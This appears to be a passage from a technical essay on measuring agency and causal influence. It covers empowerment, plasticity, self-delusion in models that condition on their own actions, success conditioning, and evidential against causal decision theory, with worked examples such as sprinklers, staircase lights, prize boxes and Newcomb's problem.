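Now take a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose the lower switch is out of sight and equally likely to be up or down, whatever the position of the upper switch. The light is then on half the time for either position of the upper switch, so that position and the state of the light share 0 bits of information, even though flipping the upper switch always changes the light.

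An experiment on the action alone corrects only the sprinkler case. The grass follows the weather whether someone forces the valve open or shut, so the experiment gives the right answer of 0 bits. But the light is on half the time whether someone forces the upper switch up or down, just as it would be if the switch were disconnected. To find the influence, they have to compare both positions of the upper switch while the lower one stays where it is.

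| | Records of action and outcome | Action set by experiment | Action set, hidden variable held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sprinkler | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Staircase light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Someone who wants to avoid the concept of cause could reply that the records were incomplete. If they included the weather and the lower switch, one could calculate the mutual information separately for each value of the hidden variable and get the last column without an experiment.

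*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which complete records aren't enough to show whether two machines influence each other. Each machine shows 0 or 1. They always show different values, and both change at every step. Each machine might be copying what the other has just shown, or reversing its own value and ignoring the other. The records would be identical either way. But if someone forced one machine to show the same value twice, the other would respond only if it was copying.

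Ay and Polani therefore define *information flow* by putting interventional probabilities where mutual information has ordinary ones:

flow(A → O) = Σ p(a) Σ p(o | do(a)) log₂ [p(o | do(a)) / p*(o)]

Here p*(o) is the average of p(o | do(a)) over the actions. When an intervention holds the receiving machine's own past fixed, the flow is 1 bit if the machines copy each other and 0 if they don't. Under this definition, influence is a causal measure.

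### Empowerment

It is better to own a corkscrew than not, even for someone with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use this example, in a survey of the subject, to introduce a measure of how much an agent *could* influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, had defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

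An agent's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of its actions and what its sensors read afterwards, taken over every way of choosing the actions at random. If each action sequence has one certain result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the sensors can distinguish. For a single action, a robot that can stay put or move one square in four directions has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of empowerment in an open space, 1 bit in a dead end and 0 bits when walled in.

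Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know that you control it. By this standard, a sprinkler controller that senses only rain has no empowerment, even if it keeps the lawn green.

If we give the controller a camera pointed at the grass, we can calculate its empowerment in the original garden. Opening the valve always makes the grass green, and shutting it leaves the grass green only if it rains, which it does on 30% of days. The controller's empowerment is the capacity of this channel from valve to grass, 0.50 bits, which it would reach by shutting the valve at random on 42% of days. The same calculation on the records of the working sprinkler gives 0 bits, because the grass in them is always green.

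Empowerment also depends on what the controller knows. On a dry day the valve determines the colour of the grass, which gives the controller 1 bit, and on a wet day it has no effect. A controller that knows the weather therefore has an average empowerment of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 bits. Salge and colleagues report the general result that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers empowerment. The staircase light is the extreme case, with 0 bits for someone who can't tell where the lower switch is and 1 bit for someone who can.

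Later measures weight the actions differently. Information flow uses the frequencies with which the system actually acts, which gives 0.48 bits for the working sprinkler. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) lets the user choose the frequencies and measures how much intervening reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If we force the valve open on half the days and shut on the others, the result is −0.44 bits, because the grass was certain to be green before we intervened. People who agree that influence is causal therefore still have to decide which aspect of it to measure.

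### Does maximising amount to intervening?

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as a channel capacity. They call channel capacity causal because it requires complete control over the input, and mutual information "acausal" because it is symmetric. The absence of a "do" from the formula for empowerment therefore does not show that maximising over actions avoids causal assumptions.

But the maximisation doesn't supply that control. It varies how often the agent takes each action while holding fixed the probability of each result given the action. In the records of the broken sprinkler, "open" always goes with brown and "shut" with green. If we treat the colours as results of the valve's position and maximise, we get 1 bit of empowerment, even though the valve isn't connected to anything. We get the correct answer, 0, only if we start from the probabilities that would hold if someone set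 the valve.

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) uses the term "schedule trap" for the mistake of treating an outside schedule as the agent's action. In a small simulated world, the schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. A modeller who mislabels the schedule as the agent's action finds 1 bit of empowerment instead of zero.

Maximising therefore counts as an intervention only if the link from action to result would stay the same if the agent chose differently. This is the modularity assumption from the introduction, which is harmless in telephone engineering, where the sender really does choose the message, but risky for a machine whose choices depend on its surroundings.

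The researchers who developed empowerment treat it as a causal measure. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) imagine removing the agent's controller and driving the "empty shell" of its body with random numbers unrelated to anything else in the system. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of an interventional channel. Neither paper requires anyone to carry out the intervention. One can calculate empowerment from records after ruling out common causes and any reverse influence, which requires causal knowledge.

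There is also an objection to measuring influence by intervention. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* doubts that a measure based on perturbing a system describes what flows through it when nobody interferes, and proposes one that doesn't perturb it. Ay and Polani concede part of the difficulty, since a little dye can trace a river because flows of water add up, but flows of information don't. This is a serious problem for studying how a brain normally processes signals. It matters less for empowerment, which was always meant to describe what an agent could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to people and explains that the maximising behaviour is a way to score a situation and doesn't predict what the person will do.

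### Directed information and plasticity

An agent's observations usually affect its later actions as well as the other way round. *Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions by their order in time:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The directed information from actions to observations measures how much, at each step, the actions so far help to predict the next observation beyond what earlier observations can predict. This quantity and the directed information from observations to later actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences.

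Directed information takes time order into account, which helps with the staircase light. If someone sets the upper switch at random ten times while the lower one stays fixed, the first result reveals the lower switch's position. Each of the nine later settings then predicts the light exactly, so the directed information is 9 bits. But ten days of the broken sprinkler give 10 bits, because each day's hidden weather sets both the valve and the grass. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) adds that directed information also fails on the machines that copy each other, since each machine's own past already predicts its next value.

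Directed information is a more reliable measure of causal influence when no relevant variables are hidden. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, shows that engineers working on channels with feedback had independently arrived at the same construction as Pearl's interventional distributions. The engineers started with variables already in causal order, so they didn't have to infer that order from the statistics.

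Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend directed information to any two stretches of time. To measure the influence of actions a to b on observations c to d, they add up, for each observation from the later of a and c onward,

I(Aₐ…A_min(b,i) ; Oᵢ | A₁…Aₐ₋₁, O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Conditioning on everything recorded before the chosen actions controls for common causes in that record, but not for unrecorded ones. The framework rules out hidden common causes by assuming that an agent's choice depends only on the history of actions and observations.

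They use the new quantity to define *plasticity*, the amount that observations influence actions:

plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A)

An agent that ignores what it observes has no plasticity. When an agent is in one particular environment, no maximisation is needed, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. The proof relies on agent and environment being defined symmetrically. Each is a function from a history to probabilities for the next signal, and what the agent receives is what the environment sends. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

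Abel and colleagues suggest that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. But by their own theorem, the environment of any such agent would also have some of each, so if the sprinkler controller is an agent, the garden is too. Cartesian frames had the same problem with their duals, and measuring the exchange in bits doesn't solve it.

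The suggestion also depends on which alternatives we consider. A thermostat has no empowerment if we measure it with the rule it actually follows, because it is deterministic, like the chess program that failed the test of Hafez and colleagues, and its actions add nothing to what its observations already reveal. If we maximise over all the rules it might have followed, it has some empowerment, but this describes the heater and the sensor more than the rule that connects them. Similarly, no agent has any plasticity in a fully deterministic environment because, as Abel and colleagues explain, such an environment could not have gone differently. They point to Pearl's interventions as a way to specify how an environment could have gone, which would put cause back into the definition.

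### The tension between them

For one agent in one environment over one period, plasticity (the environment's influence on the agent) and empowerment (the agent's influence on the environment) share a limited capacity. If actions and observations are binary, that capacity is at most 1 bit per round, and each bit used for one is unavailable for the other. Abel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of the two and show that either can reach that limit, which forces the other to zero.

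An example of this limit is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. The rooms between them mix the two. The limit only constrains an agent near the maximum, so an agent that barely interacts with its surroundings can gain plasticity and empowerment at once. An agent can also alternate between learning and controlling.

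Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, showed how to optimise plasticity directly. A Bellman equation values a situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their reward is how much information the agent's next action carries about what it has just observed. In a world with two states and two actions, the method converged on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and 0 bits of empowerment. We should expect zero empowerment because they also prove that there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

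In a larger grid, their agent chose between a room where its moves worked and a room where every move sent it to a random square. It went to the random room, where it had the most to react to but no influence over where it went next. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary and note that their equation doesn't exactly match the directed-information definition. They hope to combine plasticity with empowerment and ordinary rewards. This seems necessary because an agent can score well on plasticity by giving a different arbitrary response to each observation, without learning anything.

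This kind of plasticity is also weaker than the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, since even a thermostat with a fixed rule has some plasticity. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how much observations change the agent's policy, which would be closer to that adaptation.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics*, intervene on the correlation between a system and its environment instead of on an action. They ask how much of the mutual information between the two the system needs to survive. They imagine scrambling the correlation while leaving the system and the environment each as they were, then letting both continue. *Semantic information* is the information whose loss would make the system less able to maintain itself. They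 measure self-maintenance by how well the system keeps its entropy low.

Suppose an animal remembers whether its food is on the left or the right. Scrambling this memory leaves it equally definite but correct only half the time. If the animal then starves more often, the memory carried semantic information. Scrambling its memory of a distant rock's colour would make no difference to its survival, however accurate that memory was.

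This test separates useful correlations from useless ones, which mutual information can't do. It is a causal test because its result depends on what would happen after the scrambling. It is less suitable for machines, because few of them keep themselves in existence. A chess program that loses every game lasts as long as one that wins, unless somebody deletes it. We could include that person in the system, much as Kenton and colleagues had to include the thermostat's designers, but then we would be measuring the survival of a larger system.

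### Actions caused from within

The measures described so far average over many occasions. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) measure how far each individual action came from the agent's internal state and how far from its sensors. They use a method that Larissa Albantakis and others developed for finding the causes of single events in a network. An earlier state counts as a cause only if the later event raises the probability that the earlier state occurred. Its strength is the logarithm of that increase, after allowing for what the parts explain separately.

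The method handles the staircase light well. If the light is on, each switch is still equally likely to be up or down, so neither switch alone is the cause. But only two of the four combinations of positions are possible. The probability of the actual combination rises from ¼ to ½, so the two switches together are a cause with a strength of 1 bit.

Juel and colleagues applied this to simulated creatures with brains of up to eight on-off elements, which evolved over 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In one example, a sensor and a hidden element together caused a motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. Because one of the two elements was internal, they attributed half of that strength to causes inside the creature.

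Juel and colleagues expected harder tasks to produce more internal causation. Internal elements did cause a larger share of actions in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two, although this result comes from the 11 populations out of 50 that learned the task well. But creatures with two sensors and a more complicated task had weaker internal causes than those with the simple task. Direct causes can be misleading, because an internal element may only be passing on a signal from a sensor. Juel and colleagues therefore also traced causes back through earlier steps, and by that measure both harder tasks differed from the simple one.

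The method requires the probability of every transition between states of the network, including states it never enters in normal operation. These probabilities are easy to obtain in a simulation but nearly impossible to obtain for a brain.

### The four test cases

Applied to the four test cases from the introduction, the measures give these results:

| | Empowerment, if free to choose | Plasticity | Harm to it from scrambling | Source of its actions |
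|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | None | None | None | It takes no actions |
| Thermostat in a changeable room | Some | Some | None | The temperature |
| Random-number generator with a motor | Some, if it can sense the motor's effects | None | None | Inside |
| Trained Go policy that no longer learns | Some | Some | None | The board |

The rock has a large effect on the water but no empowerment, because it can do only one thing. The random-number generator fails the test of Abel and colleagues because nothing outside it affects the number it draws. This improves on the definition by Hafez and colleagues, which the generator meets. But the generator ranks highest for being caused from within, for the same reason that it fails the test, so independence from the environment is evidently not enough for agency.

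The thermostat and the Go policy get the same results in the first three columns, though most people would call the Go policy much more of an agent. The amounts of influence would differ, but more influence doesn't mean better steering. Salge and colleagues warn that a machine that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options, as winning a game usually does.

Suppose someone wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats a warm room and lets a cold one get colder. Its empowerment stays the same, because empowerment does not depend on the rule the thermostat follows. Its plasticity, maximised over all possible rooms, also stays the same, because its actions carry just as much information about the temperature. Neither measure depends on the temperature the thermostat was supposed to maintain.

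## Whether a machine that acts can treat its own actions as evidence

A machine that acts has to predict what will follow from its own actions, and records of someone else's actions can make those predictions wrong. For example, a gardener who waters only on dry days leaves the valve shut whenever it rains. A sprinkler controller trained on records of that gardener might shut the valve itself and then predict rain.

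A machine seems to need the distinction between conditioning and intervening to avoid this mistake, and that is probably the best engineering argument for building the concept of cause into it.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

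As long as the expert does the choosing, the model predicts well. Beforehand, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model works out where the prize must be:

P(prize in box 1 | A = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

It then predicts with certainty that the expert will find the prize, and it is right.

When the model itself chooses, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, as its own predictions suggest. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it again predicts the prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. If the model then finds a frog, it has observed something to which it gave probability 0, so it can't use Bayes' theorem to update.

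The prize's location is a confounder, because it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. It had no effect on the model's choice. Treating that choice as an intervention removes the false inference:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = P(prize in box 1) × 1 + P(prize in box 2) × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues stress that nobody can calculate this without knowing the causal structure. Suppose a host had waited for the expert to pick a box and then put the prize in it. The records would be identical, but the choice of box would determine where the prize was, so the model would be right to expect the prize in the box it chose.

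### Repeated choices

The idea goes back to Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They consider a designer who doesn't know which of several possible worlds a machine will face, but has a good policy for each. The obvious Bayesian solution is to weight each world by how well it explains the history so far, and to mix the policies accordingly. But the history includes the machine's own actions. For one round with action a and observation o, there are two ways to update the weight of a world θ:

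Conditioning: new weight ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: new weight ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and Braun compare the machine to a statistician who fits a model to data and then simulates more data from the model. The statistician would never add the simulated data to the evidence, because it only reflects what the model already implies. Their *Bayesian control rule* therefore drops the middle factor, so only observations change the weights.

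A machine can follow the rule by drawing a world at random according to the current weights and acting on the policy for that world. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for balancing exploration against earning rewards. Ortega and colleagues point out that it is usually used as a heuristic, whereas here it follows from treating past actions as interventions.

They demonstrate the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The table shows how the model's pulling an arm affects the odds that this arm, rather than a particular other arm, is the best one.

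| Result of the pull | If the model conditions on its pull | If it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | Odds multiplied by 18 | Odds multiplied by 3 |
| The arm doesn't pay | Odds multiplied by 2 | Odds divided by 3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. A model that treats its own pull as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6. A failure divides those odds by only 3, so they double with each pull even if the arm always fails.

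In two of its three twenty-round runs, the conditioning model settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled that arm nineteen times and won five rewards. The intervening model explored more, and in all three of its runs it chose the best arm for at least four of the last five pulls. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the results.

### When the delusion disappears

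If the model can see where the prize is, it learns nothing more about the location from its choice, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. In general, the delusion does not arise when no hidden confounder remains. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect may be negligible in many practical domains, because the observations soon reveal whatever the expert knew.

Where a confounder remains, they propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The machine picks an action, and an expert who can see the hidden variable then reveals what they would have done. Training rewards the machine for having given the expert's action a high probability, but the episode continues from the machine's own action. The trained machine behaves as if it treated its past actions as interventions, though it need not contain a causal graph, because the causal knowledge is in the design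 of the training.

This method needs an available expert, because a fixed set of records doesn't show what the expert would have done after the machine made a different move. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such records alone as an open problem, and later work has approached it by making assumptions about the confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates factors that the expert could see but the machine couldn't from noise that affected both the situation and the expert's actions without the expert seeing it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this to factors that change during an episode and that the expert only partly knows. It also describes research on which causal graphs allow an imitator to match an expert exactly.

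Letting the machine act and then training it on the results is a remedy that needs no graph. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a padlock that opens when fifteen switches are in the right positions. Ten positions were the same in every game and five varied. The model learned from experts who always knew the whole code, so it came to expect the lock to open once someone had flipped the last switches.

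When the model played by itself, its predictions about the lock were far from the truth, with a divergence of 1.39. The experimenters then trained it further on its own games, marking the failures as failures, and the divergence fell to 0.18. The model found the code about as often as before (17% of games against 16%), so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions. The failures had to be marked for this to work. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text, with nothing to show which statements were false, will only confirm its delusions.

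### Asking for success

Some systems choose actions by conditioning on a desired result. A *decision transformer*, for example, learns from records to predict actions from the situation and the eventual reward. To use it, someone specifies a high reward, and the model predicts the action that would go with that reward. Ortega and colleagues argue that this can produce the same delusion, because choosing the goal is itself an action, and conditioning on it gives false information about the hidden variable.

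Suppose a trader can tell when a share is about to rise, which happens on one day in ten. On those days the trader buys and gains $100. On other days, when buying would lose $100, the trader holds cash and earns $10. A model is trained only on records of the trader's actions and gains. If someone asks it for a $100 gain, it will always buy, because every $100 gain in the records came from buying. Without the trader's foresight, it will lose an average of $80 a day, since asking for a gain doesn't affect whether the share rises.

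Conditioning on success can still be safe. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that copying only the successful actions of an existing policy never makes that policy worse, provided that the learner can see the state the policy used to choose its actions. A learner that cannot see this state may do worse. In the sprinkler's records, the sprinkler was on for the 70% of days without rain, so the grass was always green. A learner without a rain sensor would turn it on at random on 70% of days, and the grass would be green only 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 79% of the time.

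Even when the guarantee holds, the improvement may be tiny. In Russo's example, two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy starts by choosing each equally often. One step of success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between this policy and always choosing the better arm. However, Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the step converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took.

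A card game from Douglas and colleagues illustrates this process. A player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. A model that imitates the winners will start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it always chooses two more diamonds after starting with one. It makes its first choice as if a worse player were going to make the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*, and the confounder here is the player's own future policy. Imitating the winners raises the success rate from 3/8 to 2/3. If the model then retrains on its own wins, the odds of its starting with a diamond double each time,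 from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.

Asking for an unusually high reward causes a different problem, even without a hidden confounder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes are partly random, this favours actions that occasionally pay very well over actions with a high average reward. If one arm always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, asking for 1 selects the second arm. Russo found the same in a simulation with a hundred arms. Raising the threshold for success improved the policy at first, but beyond a certain point the policy began to favour volatile arms and did worse than the starting policy.

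### Language models and their own words

Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined chatbot at a taco restaurant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it. Douglas and colleagues explain how this could happen using a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author usually know who it is, so a model trained on what people write may treat its own guess as if it came from someone who knew.

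Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models' earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They had language models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of the most likely continuation, or that leaving earlier reasoning out of the conversation may have helped.

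*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across eleven models and eight reasoning tasks. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. This looks more like copying than delusion, because the models repeated the structure of an error even after identifying it. A deluded model would wrongly treat the earlier attempt as evidence that something was true.

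*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports the closest test of delusion proper. It inserted a "Yes" or "No" as if the model had given that answer, then measured how this changed the model's answer to a different question. For example, the model might appear to have said that chess is a sport, and then have to say whether chess is physically demanding. The inserted answer shifted the next one in all 22 models, and removing a single direction from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The inserted word contains no information about chess. However, the main version of the experiment asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and someone who calls chess a sport may well differ from someone who doesn't about how demanding it is. Some of the shift could therefore be a sensible inference about the imaginary respondent.

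These results show that a language model's own output influences what it generates next, sometimes harmfully. They are weaker evidence that models make the specific error in the box example, because none of the experiments isolates a hidden fact that the original writers knew.

### Actions as indices

Ortega and colleagues remark that control theory and reinforcement learning normally avoid the delusion without using a do-operator. These fields treat an action as an *index* that selects one distribution from a family, rather than as a random variable that the model predicts. Opening box 1 has one distribution of outcomes and opening box 2 has another. Selecting between them isn't an observation, so there is nothing to condition on. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes the value in an intervention as "a fixed index denoting a control signal set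 externally".

The statistician Philip Dawid built a whole approach to causal inference on this idea, known as the decision-theoretic approach. It describes a problem by a set of *regimes*, which are different ways in which the data could arise. For the boxes, there is a regime in which the expert chooses, one in which someone sets the choice to box 1, and one in which someone sets it to box 2. The regime is not random, and nobody has to give it a probability. To learn about one regime from records of another, a statistician has to say what they have in common. Two assumptions are enough here:

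- The prize is equally likely to be in either box in every regime.
- Given where the prize is and which box is open, what the chooser finds doesn't depend on the regime.

It follows that the chance of a prize is 1/2 when someone sets the choice to box 1. The derivation uses only ordinary probabilities, with no graph and no claims about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Dawid objected to such counterfactual claims because no data could test them.

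Whether this dispenses with cause depends on how much the word implies. Dawid's approach uses no arrows and doesn't require every variable to have a mechanism that someone could change separately. But the first assumption is that the prize's location stays the same however someone sets the choice. On the interventionist definition, that is what it means for the choice not to affect the location. The records can't confirm this assumption, because they cover only the expert's regime and would be identical if the host had placed the prize after the choice.

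Calling an action an index doesn't supply the missing information either. An engineer could index outcomes by the expert's choice, read the probabilities off the records, and get a table in which every box contains the prize. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) states the problem generally: demonstrations reflect the expert's observational distribution, whereas an imitator acting on its own policy produces an interventional one. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this because the machine gathers its data by acting. Its table of outcomes then describes the regime in which the machine will use it, so no assumption has to be carried over from another regime. The index therefore hides a causal assumption only when the machine learns from someone else's trials.

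### The evidential reply

*Evidential decision theory*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed and Arif Ahmed has more recently defended, rejects the idea that a rational agent needs a separate concept of intervention. The agent should choose the action that it would be best to learn it had performed. *Causal decision theory*, associated with Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, tells the agent to consider only what its action would bring about. If u(o) is the value of an outcome, we can write the two rules as:

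Evidential value of a = Σ P(o | A = a) × u(o)

Causal value of a = Σ P(o | do(A = a)) × u(o)

Defenders of the evidential rule have a good answer to the box example. The deluded model conditioned on "box 1 is open" but not on the fact that it had picked the box at random, which was also available to it. An agent should condition on all its available information, including its own reasons for acting. Given that the choice was random, the probability of a prize is 1/2, so the evidential rule gives the right answer without a do-operator.

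Philosophers call a similar argument the tickle defence. Suppose that a gene causes both a craving to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the gene. But someone who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about the gene from smoking, so the evidential rule gives them no reason to abstain. In causal terms, knowing one's reasons removes the confounding, as long as the confounder affects the action only through those reasons.

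The machine still needs the probability of a prize given a random choice, and its records contain no random choices. It could learn this probability from experience. Suppose it starts by giving probability 1/2 to each of two possibilities: its choices are as well informed as the expert's, or they are random. Before opening its first box, it expects a prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The first frog it finds rules out the first possibility, and from then on it predicts correctly. But if it has to be right the first time, it needs an assumption about how its situation differs from the expert's, which the causal model provided.

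The defence also requires the machine to know its own reasons. It may be able to tell which words are its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a user inserts out-of-character words into a Claude model's reply, the model typically says, correctly, that it didn't intend them. Knowing what it is inclined to do is harder. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test and found a correlation of only 0.04 between prediction and behaviour. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. A model that knows so little about its own inclinations can't rely on conditioning on them.

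An agent can also know too much about its own choice. If it can infer with certainty from its reasons that it will take box 1, it assigns probability 0 to taking box 2, so it can't calculate what to expect given that it takes box 2.

### Newcomb's problem

In the box example, a well-informed evidential agent and a causal agent agree. Newcomb's problem is designed to make them disagree even when they accept the same facts. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

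| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential rule recommends taking only the opaque box:

Opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The recommendation doesn't depend on near-perfect prediction. At these stakes, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

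The causal theorist replies with a dominance argument. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case, so the agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would hope that the agent took both, whatever it contained.

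Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box usually leave as millionaires and people who take both usually don't. Causal theorists accept this, but say that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and that by the time they choose, it's too late to benefit from acquiring that disposition.

The tickle defence could reconcile the two sides. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent had already noticed, the choice would provide no further evidence, and the evidential rule would also recommend taking both boxes. But if we stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate even about people who know their own inclinations, the disagreement remains and is not due to missing information.

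Evidential and causal theorists disagree about which of Dawid's regimes should supply the probabilities. When the agent decides for itself, its choice and the prediction match 99% of the time. If somebody forced its choice at random, they would match only half the time. The evidential theorist uses the probabilities from the regime the agent is actually in. The causal theorist uses those from the forced regime, because they isolate what the choice brings about. In the box example, the model's random pick had no connection to the prize's location, so it made no difference whether the model picked or somebody forced it to. When a program faces a predictor that has a copy of its code, however, its choice and the prediction come from the same computation. Treating the choice as an outside intervention then misdescribes how it came about, even if the dominance argument is correct.

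### Agents that predict themselves

Recent theories describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that uses a single distribution to predict both actions and observations. Each action then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. They describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

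Wyeth and Hutter prove that counting its own actions as evidence can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment, in which each observation simply repeats the action before it. A certain sequence of actions would keep the agent doubting this pattern forever. But no computer program could generate that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. When they rescaled the agent's predictions so that the probabilities always add up to 1, it learned to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it took. So counting one's own actions as evidence doesn't always lead to lasting delusion. Whether the rescaling result extends to random environments is an open question.

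Treating its own actions as evidence may even benefit a machine. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, consider two copies of the same AI system playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 2 more points if the other copy cooperates and 1 more if it defects, so a causal agent defects. An evidential agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points for both cooperating with 1 for both defecting, and cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate with any player that has more than a 5 in 7 chance of making the same choice.

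Meulemans and colleagues develop this into a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such agents can use their own behaviour to predict other agents that came from the same base model or learned similar solutions. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. The deluded model in the box example didn't meet this condition, because it had no hypothesis in which an uninformed machine made the choice. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple universes initially expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a universe containing similar agents has a shorter description.

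They prove that these agents end up close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. However, experience corrects only beliefs about what actually happens. If two agents always cooperate, neither finds out what the other would do if it defected, so the belief that keeps them cooperating, "if I defect, so will the other", could be false without either observing anything to contradict it.

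## Whether capable agents must learn causal models

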